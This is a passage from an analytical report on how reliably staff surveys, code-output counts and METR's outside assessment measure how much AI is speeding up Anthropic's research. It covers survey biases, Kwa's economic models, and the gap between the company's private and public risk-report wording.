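METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

A true report of a speedup can overstate how much AI has advanced someone's research. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 36 hours of a week on ordinary work and the other four using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the academic can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But nobody would have spent three weeks building that website, and the academic's research is no further along than it would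 have been without AI.

METR suspects that Anthropic's employees have been answering this kind of question in the company's surveys. If so, the overstatement may well grow as models improve, because better agents make more of these low-value jobs quick enough to be worth doing. Some of the extra work does matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher whose colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because each would have needed a day or two of coding. With AI they were running many more experiments. The added experiments are presumably worth less on average than the ones researchers would have made time for anyway.

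METR's survey has its own weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR designed two of the questions to get nearly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

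METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans slightly towards thinking that the staff corrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that AI helps less in their jobs.

### What Anthropic's staff have reported

Anthropic has asked its employees about AI's effect on their work several times, including in polls on Slack, the workplace messaging service.

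| Date | Who answered | Typical estimate, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 staff | 1.5 times as productive |
| February 2026 | 16 technical staff, about Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (range 1.3 to 8) |
| April 2026 | 130 people in a Slack poll, about Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| October 2026 | Staff in informal Slack polls, about the best internal model | 12 times |

The estimates rose eightfold in 14 months. Better models must explain some of that, but the polls also asked different questions of different groups of people. For the February survey, Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles, and it noted that their estimates were lower than those in earlier surveys of its heaviest users. So the result can depend on who is asked, even when the model stays the same.

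Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was giving Anthropic the fourfold uplift its staff had estimated. It also asked how far Anthropic endorsed that number, since the company had written that it took the estimate seriously.

*Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), a summary of the company's findings from that year, mentions engineers who worried about losing their skills and deliberately practised without Claude. Those engineers at least had a recent memory of working without it, which most of their colleagues may have lacked.

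### A survey used as safety evidence

The February survey mattered most as evidence about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, but the company's tests no longer showed this clearly. The model reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal test suite. In another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that Anthropic had set as the threshold for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the 16 employees it surveyed. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. According to the report, none of them believed it could.

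METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with that result. One was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%". Someone who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw almost none, although a 45% chance would be alarming in a safety assessment.

Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic selected these people because their answers implied more risk, which made the result much more likely to move down than up. Similarly, it later investigated only claims that Mythos Preview had made a major contribution. METR had no reason to think anyone had strongly pressured the five, but it saw only summaries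 of the conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and Anthropic counted that as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised risk report.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey opened with a statement that staff's answers would help to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and about whether employees could judge such a question at all, especially for a model they had not used for long.

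METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but the survey did little to support that conclusion. In its summary, METR (2026) says it relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research since its release. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the company's original report.

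The problems with this survey mostly made AI look less capable, while the website problem makes it look more useful, so no standard discount would correct every staff survey. The right correction depends on what the company asked and why.

### Twelve times faster at what?

According to Brinsa, staff voted in the October 2026 polls with emoji reactions. METR treated the twelvefold average as very loose evidence. Slack shows people in a channel how their colleagues have reacted, so early votes can influence later ones. A few extreme votes can also dominate an ordinary average. If nine people vote for 3 and one votes for 93, the average is 12.

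The twelvefold figure, even if accurate, would measure researcher uplift. Anthropic's models would not necessarily be improving 12 times as fast, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips. METR's estimate that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled measures acceleration instead.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Research on better methods would have to go roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally to that research, and computing power grows no faster than before, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep speeding up to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic would need a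 labour speedup of about 10 times by now, which is close to what staff reported.

The match only weakly supports the poll, because Cotra says that a substantially higher or lower requirement is also plausible. Under Redwood Research's formula, however, which makes no allowance for easy ideas running out, a true uplift of 12 would make overall progress nearly three times as fast, and an uplift of only about 5.3 would double the pace. By that formula, staff overestimated their uplift by a factor of more than two, even if AI caused all of the acceleration that METR found.

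### Waiting, enthusiasm and nothing to compare with

Agents make it hard to say how long a task took. Some programmers in METR's second trial worked on something else while an agent was running, then struggled to report their time. If an agent runs for two hours and its user spends ten minutes giving instructions and checking the result, the user could report either figure, and they differ by a factor of 12. Running several agents at once makes it even less clear which hours belong to which task.

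Staff asked how much faster AI makes a particular task may also forget to count the time they spend supervising agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and they may leave that work out of their estimates too.

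Researchers can't blind a trial of AI tools as they can a drug trial, because programmers always know whether AI is available. This makes it hard to remove the effect of enthusiasm from their estimates. Anthropic's employees are also rating their own company's product, which many of them helped to build.

The most basic problem is that staff have nothing to compare their work with. They have to imagine how the past month would have gone without AI, including which jobs they would have skipped or done differently. This gets harder the longer they have worked with agents.

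Company records can replace some of this guesswork. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, because the two groups may differ in other ways. But models were improving and employees were gaining experience over the same months, and people may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it. Output can also rise faster than its value, which is why Kwa needs extra assumptions to estimate researcher uplift from code counts.

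### A better survey

The most useful change would be to ask about value. METR asks staff how many months people would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. An employee who spent part of the month on a website that nobody needed could then give it little weight. METR also asks how many people with the same skills but no AI the team would have to hire as a replacement. The answer to this second question should be larger, since several people have to coordinate, but METR did not clearly find this in its results.

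METR recommends putting such questions to managers or to people who study productivity inside the company, because they may judge the value of the work more objectively. This seems worth trying, but in the 2025 trial, outside experts' forecasts were further off than the programmers' own, though managers, unlike those experts, see what their teams deliver. A developer could ask both groups and publish their answers separately.

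For questions about risk, METR wants developers to use neutral wording, survey more people, and either let respondents give any percentage or offer an option such as "less than 1%". It also wants developers to state how long each respondent had used the model and with what kind of access. If developers follow up on answers, they should choose them at random from the full set, including the reassuring ones.

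Asking the same people again a year later would partly test their judgment. In METR's survey, the median respondent put the value of their work at 1.3 times its no-AI level in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If the same people report 5 times in March 2027, then either AI improved faster than they expected or they are poor judges of its effect. Records of their output could help show which.

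None of these changes provides the missing comparison. METR also asked people how much pay they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of faster work. It suggests making the question more realistic by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. A developer that chose those people at random and recorded what everyone delivered would also have a comparison group.

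## What does eight times as much code say about the speed of research?

Code counts avoid the main weakness of staff surveys, because a company's systems log every merged line and nobody has to guess. Working out what those lines are worth is harder. Kwa tried to do this for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output, and concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researcher uplift, with a best guess of about 2.5. The mathematics is easy to check, but the conclusion depends mostly on whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line was before AI, and at least one of Kwa's colleagues at METR doubts that it is.

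### The simple model

Kwa's simple model is the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which uplift is M^β, where M is the factor by which code output rose and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. The model holds constant the amount of other work, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If coding took half the time before AI and code output rose eightfold, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

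The value of one half for β is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. Nobody measured it, and the uplift estimate depends heavily on it. Uplift would be exactly 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70%. Kwa keeps β at one half for simplicity and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

The eightfold increase is also an average. Anthropic attributed it to "the typical engineer", but Kwa notes that it is based on total code divided by the number of contributors, not on the median engineer's output. If half of a team merges 14 times as much code as before and the other half merges twice as much, the average is still 8, but the average uplift falls to 2.6.

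### Why a more general model gives almost the same answer

Cobb-Douglas fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa's more general model, CES (constant elasticity of substitution), lets this vary through a number, σ. When σ is 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is well above 1, either can easily replace the other. Setting σ to 1 gives Cobb-Douglas.

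If *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding and *U* is researcher uplift, the model has two formulas:

- U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))
- M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Anthropic published M but not g, so we have to choose a σ, find the g that makes M equal 8, and use that g to calculate U. With σ at 2 and β at one half, the formulas simplify to U = (g + 1)/2 and M = g²/U. Setting M to 8 gives a g of 4.83 and an uplift of 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are similar.

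| σ | Speed of coding per hour, compared with no AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work, because researchers change how they spend their time. If extra code is of little use without other work, they spend less time coding, so only an enormous coding speedup could have produced eight times as much code. That speedup also frees many hours for other work. If code substitutes well for other work, they code nearly all week, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code.

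These effects nearly cancel only because 8 is close to e², or 7.39, where the first-order effect of σ on uplift disappears. With 20 times as much code, the same formulas give an uplift from 3.4 to 6.0 for σ between 0.5 and 2. So this method will become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

Even so, code output is a better starting point than coding speed, because it also reflects how much time researchers chose to spend on code, which is a clue to how useful they found coding. If Anthropic had instead reported that researchers wrote eight times as much code per hour, the same range of σ would have given an uplift between 2.2 and 4.5.

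### When AI mostly speeds up the less important code

AI probably helps more with a throwaway script than with the code for a huge training run. Kwa therefore splits coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes work is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes work. For example, if low-stakes coding became 27 times as fast, high-stakes coding would become three times as fast. Kwa also assumes that neither kind is a good substitute for the other.

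In the middle case, where each kind took half of coding time before AI, researchers have to write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast to produce eight times as much code overall. They then produce about 11.8 times as much low-stakes code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code, an average of 8. But the value of the code is only 6.2 times as high, because extra low-stakes code can't make up for scarce high-stakes code. With Kwa's assumptions, this value is the harmonic mean of 11.8 and 4.2. The square root of 6.2 gives an uplift of 2.49.

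Uplift ranges from 2.66, if low-stakes code took 30% of coding time before AI, to 2.33, if it took 90%. Changing how well the two kinds of code substitute for each other moves these results by up to 17%, but they stay above 2.

### From faster researchers to faster research

Kwa converts uplift into research speed-up using Redwood Research's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. Holding computing power constant isolates AI's contribution, so an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. An uplift well above 2 is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress.

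Redwood's allowance for bigger training runs would lower the 1.77 to about 1.5. The estimate also depends on the exponents, since an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research 1.37 times with an exponent of 0.3 for labour and 2.07 times with 0.7. So someone who accepted every earlier step could still put the research speedup at Anthropic above or below two times.

In practice, computing power grows, and Kwa assumes it triples every year. That alone multiplies the effective input to research by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years and uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5.1 times as fast. AI would contribute only a factor of 2, just enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. Kwa finds this alarming because a threshold that counts only AI's contribution could be reached long after research had become much faster.

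More computing power may also be partly a response to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. The share depends partly on whether one also credits AI with the chips that Anthropic bought because of it.

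### Longer code and less useful code

AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial of programmers, ten people completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa calls the central estimate of 1.83 "sketchy", and the tools in that trial are now very old. If that estimate held at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would shrink to 4.4-fold, and uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08 under the model with low-stakes and high-stakes code.

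Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline. Output then rose to 5.8 times the baseline in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Switching from human code to AI code can't explain that later growth if the switch had mostly happened already. Kwa's argument is good as long as newer models are not much wordier than older ones, but Kwa has only anecdotes about that. Kwa also warns that researchers who no longer have time to read their code might let it bloat.

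Studies of AI-written code elsewhere mostly support the worry. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports a recurring finding that AI code is longer than necessary and gets worse as agents extend it. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents often write new code when they could have reused existing code. Reviewers still reacted more favourably to the agents' contributions than to people's, so human review may not keep the repetition out.

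However, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) were shorter than human-written ones in Python, Java and C, probably because the AI left out code to handle errors and unusual cases. These findings can all be true if AI writes short functions that do less and repeat one another. Correcting for length alone would then miss part of the difference between old code and new.

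Some of the new code does work that hardly needed doing. Kwa's examples from METR include drawing a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Such code still has some value. If AI makes a job 25 times as fast and a researcher then thinks it worth doing, the result should be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code that would have taken just as long to write by hand.

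Companies find it hard to be more exact than that. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, describes an organisation whose AI-written code rose from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. Someone there said the AI was clearly doing something, but added, "I also don't know what the delta is worth".

Counting how much code people later delete wouldn't show how much code was useful either. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents make it easy to build several versions of a solution before choosing one, and that the discarded versions may have been very useful for a short time. This is probably more true of research than of most software.

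### Time, contributors and finished work

All of Kwa's models assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps research. But researchers might also write code because agents are fun to use or because their employer encourages it, and they may misjudge how useful AI is, as the programmers in METR's trial did. In these models, a large amount of code implies that the code was worth the time, so enthusiasm for agents would raise the estimated uplift.

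Output per contributor also depends on who is counted, and Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the previous 12 months. Suppose 100 people write 100 units of code, of which 40 occasional contributors write only four between them. If those 40 stop and drop out of the count, output per contributor rises from 1 to 1.6 without anyone writing more. Agents can also lower the average by letting salespeople and other newcomers write a little code. Kwa thinks a big distortion is unlikely. A more serious possibility, which Kwa mentions in a footnote, is that much of the gain was in work outside research. Anthropic also builds products, and faster work on those does little for its next model.

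*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence, from outside Anthropic, on how much extra code turns into finished work. It studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who started using interactive coding agents changed 741% more lines, or 8.4 times as many, very close to Anthropic's multiple. But they submitted only 65% more sets of changes for review and published only 20% more software releases.

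Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 2.9 for 8.4 times as much code, far more than the rise in releases suggests. But a release can contain more than it used to, and AI researchers are mostly trying to learn things rather than publish software. Demirer and colleagues also had no direct measure of quality. I expect the true gain for those developers is between the two figures.

Their estimate of σ, about 0.25 between code and the human effort needed to turn it into a product, also conflicts with Kwa's view that anything under 0.5 is implausible for Anthropic. Putting 0.25 into Kwa's formulas still gives an uplift of about 2.5, but only if researchers code about 270 times as fast and spend under 2% of their time coding. If 0.25 were right for AI research, a more believable explanation would be that Anthropic's staff write far more code than their research needs. The comparison is loose,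 though, because Demirer and colleagues fitted their number to older autocomplete tools, and it describes the stages of making software rather than a researcher's week.

### If only a third of the code counts

Nate Rush, one of the METR researchers behind the programmer trial, commented on a draft of Kwa's analysis. Rush agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number, since early on "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush was also more worried about who counts as a contributor. Rush wrote that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times and the argument no longer holds.

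Neither Rush nor Kwa published the rest of that calculation, but the formulas above are enough to finish it. Dividing 8 by 1.5 gives 5.3, and halving that gives about 2.7 times as much real code. The square root of that gives an uplift of 1.63, and 1.63^0.55 gives a speed-up of 1.31. The choice of σ matters more at 2.7 times the code than it did at 8 times, and values from 0.5 to 2 give an uplift between 1.8 and 1.5.

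The first three rows of the table use Kwa's uplift figures. The last row and all of the final column were calculated for this report using the same formulas.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Speed-up with Kwa's conversion | Speed-up if a third of progress comes from bigger training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.5 |
| AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 | 1.6 to 1.7 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
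| The same, and code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84 to 2.08 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Rush's objection | 1.63 | 1.31 | 1.2 |

Rush's numbers are illustrative guesses, and the uplift in the last row is probably a little too low. That row counts half of the code as worthless, but Kwa's models already count each extra line as worth less than the one before, so the row partly discounts the same code twice. All four rows also leave out any help from AI with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2 in the top row and from 1.63 to 1.9 in the bottom one.

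But Redwood's low-confidence guess for uplift from Mythos Preview was only 1.55x. The eightfold figure is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but it can't show that the pace has doubled, because it would also fit a speed-up as small as 1.2x.

An experiment that did not count code also found a sizeable gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model as much as possible. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

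Wordy code and needless side projects can't inflate that result, because everyone had the same goal. But the pilot compared two models rather than comparing AI with no AI, and the task was the well-defined kind that models do best. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and only coding sped up this much, Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of about 1.3, on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already provided.

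### Which internal figures would settle it

The most useful figures would be the shares of their time that Anthropic's researchers spent coding before AI and spend coding now. The earlier share is β, which Kwa had to guess. The current share would help estimate σ, since Kwa's model implies a current share of 17% if σ is 0.5 and 83% if σ is 2.

Wordiness is also measurable. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a test of how agents' code degrades as they extend it, calculates the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Anthropic could run the same check on samples of its code from 2024 and 2026. It could also have a model delete as many lines as it can without changing what the code does, then compare how much of each sample is left.

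Anthropic could also break the eightfold figure down into research and product code and give the number of contributors in each quarter. It would be harder to find out how much of the new research code was worth writing. Anthropic would probably have to ask the people who wrote it, and their answers would have the same problems as staff surveys.

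## What did outside assessors find when they saw internal evidence?

Kwa had only one published figure to work from. Another team at METR later saw much more, because Anthropic let it study unpublished data for eleven weeks in 2026. Most of that team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI had probably become the main reason. On 5 November, METR published this assessment and a review of what Anthropic had written about automated research in its August risk report. These two documents are the best available check on a developer's self-reports, but Anthropic removed so much of the supporting evidence that readers have to trust METR's judgement.

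### What METR could see

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR called its access to internal data "unprecedented", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The data included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts and analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

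Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on scores Anthropic supplied. Any mistakes Anthropic made in running the tests would also affect METR's results.

Some of the most useful data were the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees. Unreleased models have no launch date, and staff may use other models for some time before launch. METR could use the internal dates to put both kinds of model on one timeline.

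METR had also assessed Anthropic's work on different terms in the previous two months. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of the August risk report.

| METR's work | Main evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's control over the text |
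|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it before METR signed it off |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November | About fifteen interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

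Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely, but it removed nothing. In November, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, yet readers saw far less of the evidence it relied on, probably because the team had seen more information that competitors would want. Anyone judging an outside assessment should therefore consider what the developer removed as well as its formal rights.

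Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk wrote the assessment, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. Rush had warned Kwa against concluding too much from Anthropic's code output, and Whitfill had co-written the study of whether a shortage of computing power would hold research back. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. The result is somewhat more convincing because the assessors seem to have started out inclined to find less.

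### How much faster the models are improving

METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
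| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Trend when all developers' models are included | 1.4 | – |
| Anthropic's figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | – |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, which would mean no acceleration, but Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover uncertainty about which models to include, and it depends on the index's assumptions being correct.

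Those assumptions matter because capability has no natural unit. To turn benchmark results into points, an index's builders have to assume how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption helps determine, for example, whether a rise from 50% to 70% on a very hard test is worth four points or eight. If recent models have gained most on the hardest tests, stretching that part of the scale makes recent progress look faster. METR tried several assumptions and got results from 1.1, which means hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

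The result of 1.4 raises the separate question of whether Anthropic was merely catching up. If its models trailed the best ones in 2025, some of its later progress came from closing that gap. If the gap was five points and Anthropic closed it within a year, for example, the other 24 points would be only 1.6 times the old rate. However, METR also considered the possibility that other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Those models' scores would then exaggerate how capable AI already was in 2025 and make later progress across the industry look slower than it was, so 1.4 would be too low. The public figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

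METR, an outside team with internal data, estimated more acceleration than Anthropic had reported, mainly because its estimate included newer, unreleased models. Both estimates used an index that Anthropic had built. Bot Mutiny adds that models are increasingly reaching the top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. This makes further improvement harder to detect and the estimate more dependent on the few tests that are still difficult.

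METR's overall estimate of about 2 also draws on evidence that readers can't see, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) left out this restriction when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was unsure how far the finding extends to messier work. Choosing what to research is one example of such work, and people at Anthropic still do most of it.

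It is also unclear what the trend means for the future. In September Anthropic described the jump in scores with Mythos Preview as a one-time event, after which progress continued at the old pace. METR's data on newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace look more plausible. But a lasting change could be a single step up to a new steady pace or the start of a feedback loop in which progress keeps getting faster. Globaia cites a commentary by Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, who argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a loop does. A single year of faster progress is not enough to distinguish the two.

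### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. But by October 2026, its best guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR attached substantial uncertainty to it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Readers can see how the 1.9 depends on the index but have almost no way to examine the 80%, which matters more for deciding whether AI is speeding up its own development.

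METR's description of what AI was doing helps a little. The models mainly assisted researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. One researcher described testing ideas that people used to skip. AI could plausibly speed up research this way without replacing anyone, but no public evidence shows that the extra experiments produced 80% of the gain.

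Even a precise acceleration of 2 would not mean a research speed-up of 2, because the first compares Anthropic with its own past and the second with an imagined Anthropic that has no AI. The two are related as follows:

Research speed-up now = acceleration × research speed-up in the earlier period ÷ change in pace from everything else

"Everything else" includes hiring, more computing power, and good ideas becoming harder to find. The examples below assume an acceleration of 2.

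| Research speed-up in the earlier period | Change in pace from everything else | Research speed-up now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 1 (no change) | 2 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| 1.1 | 0.8 (ideas have become harder to find) | 2.75 |

The 1.15 comes from METR's guess about AI's share. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributed a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributed the remaining factor of 1.15. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, made a similar conversion and got about 1.7, according to Globaia.

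That figure covers only the increase since the earlier period, when AI was probably already helping a little. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 1.5 times as productive. Allowing for a small earlier speed-up of 1.1 raises the current one to 1.91. The last row of the table conflicts with METR's view that other factors contributed to the acceleration, but it shows why a speed-up can be larger than the acceleration it produces.

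METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further, and saw no clear one in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it acknowledged that it might be missing some. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

### What Anthropic left out in August

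Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report while METR was working at the company. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison was with how fast the work would have gone without AI.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

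Anthropic's public statement sounded more certain than its private assessment because it left out that a speed-up above a factor of 2 was plausible. The statement did match the company's best estimate of 1.97, and Anthropic had a reason to lean lower if it thought that estimate was probably too high. But nobody can measure the pace of research closely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.2, so readers couldn't tell how close to 2 Anthropic's estimate was.

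Brinsa calls the 1.97 figure an acceleration, which could correspond to a research speed-up above or below 2. METR nevertheless treated the figure as relevant to Anthropic's claim. Even without that figure, the public version gave readers less warning than Anthropic's private wording, which already allowed for a speed-up of more than 2.

The private estimate is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published calculation from April that doubling its pace of progress would take a researcher uplift of about 40. Staff reported an uplift of only 12 in the October Slack polls, and the figure was presumably lower in August. If Anthropic privately estimated a factor close to 2 in August, it had probably changed its formula since April or was measuring something narrower than overall progress.

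METR concluded that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, and also found that they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant to give notice before the danger becomes serious. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

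In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for details that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose, and he found the August document moderately encouraging, provided the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's review checked for omissions on one question and found that Anthropic had left out something important. Readers learned of the omission less than three months later, but only because Anthropic had let METR see the private version.

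### What a drug regulator has that METR lacked

Turner's team did something similar to METR when it compared the FDA's files on antidepressant trials with the published papers. Both could measure the gap between what an organisation knew and what the public read. But the two cases differ in several ways, most of which make METR's findings less secure.

Drug companies have to give the FDA their trial results, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could turn down its requests. Turner's team also had a list of trials, so it could show that 22 of the 36 unsuccessful or questionable ones had never appeared in a journal. METR saw a great deal, but without an equivalent list of Anthropic's internal measurements, it could not calculate what share of the relevant evidence it had seen.

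The FDA could also judge each trial by a main outcome chosen in advance. Anthropic had not recorded, before the results came in, which index settings or models would decide whether research had accelerated, so METR had to choose among reasonable analyses after seeing the data. METR handled this well by reporting the full range from 1.1 to 2.9, but a plan dated before October 2025 would have made the 1.9 figure much stronger evidence.

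Turner's team could also publish what it found in the regulator's files. The researchers who reanalysed Study 329 had poor access to the patient files but could report their results in detail. METR had much better access but could not publish most of the evidence it thought mattered most.

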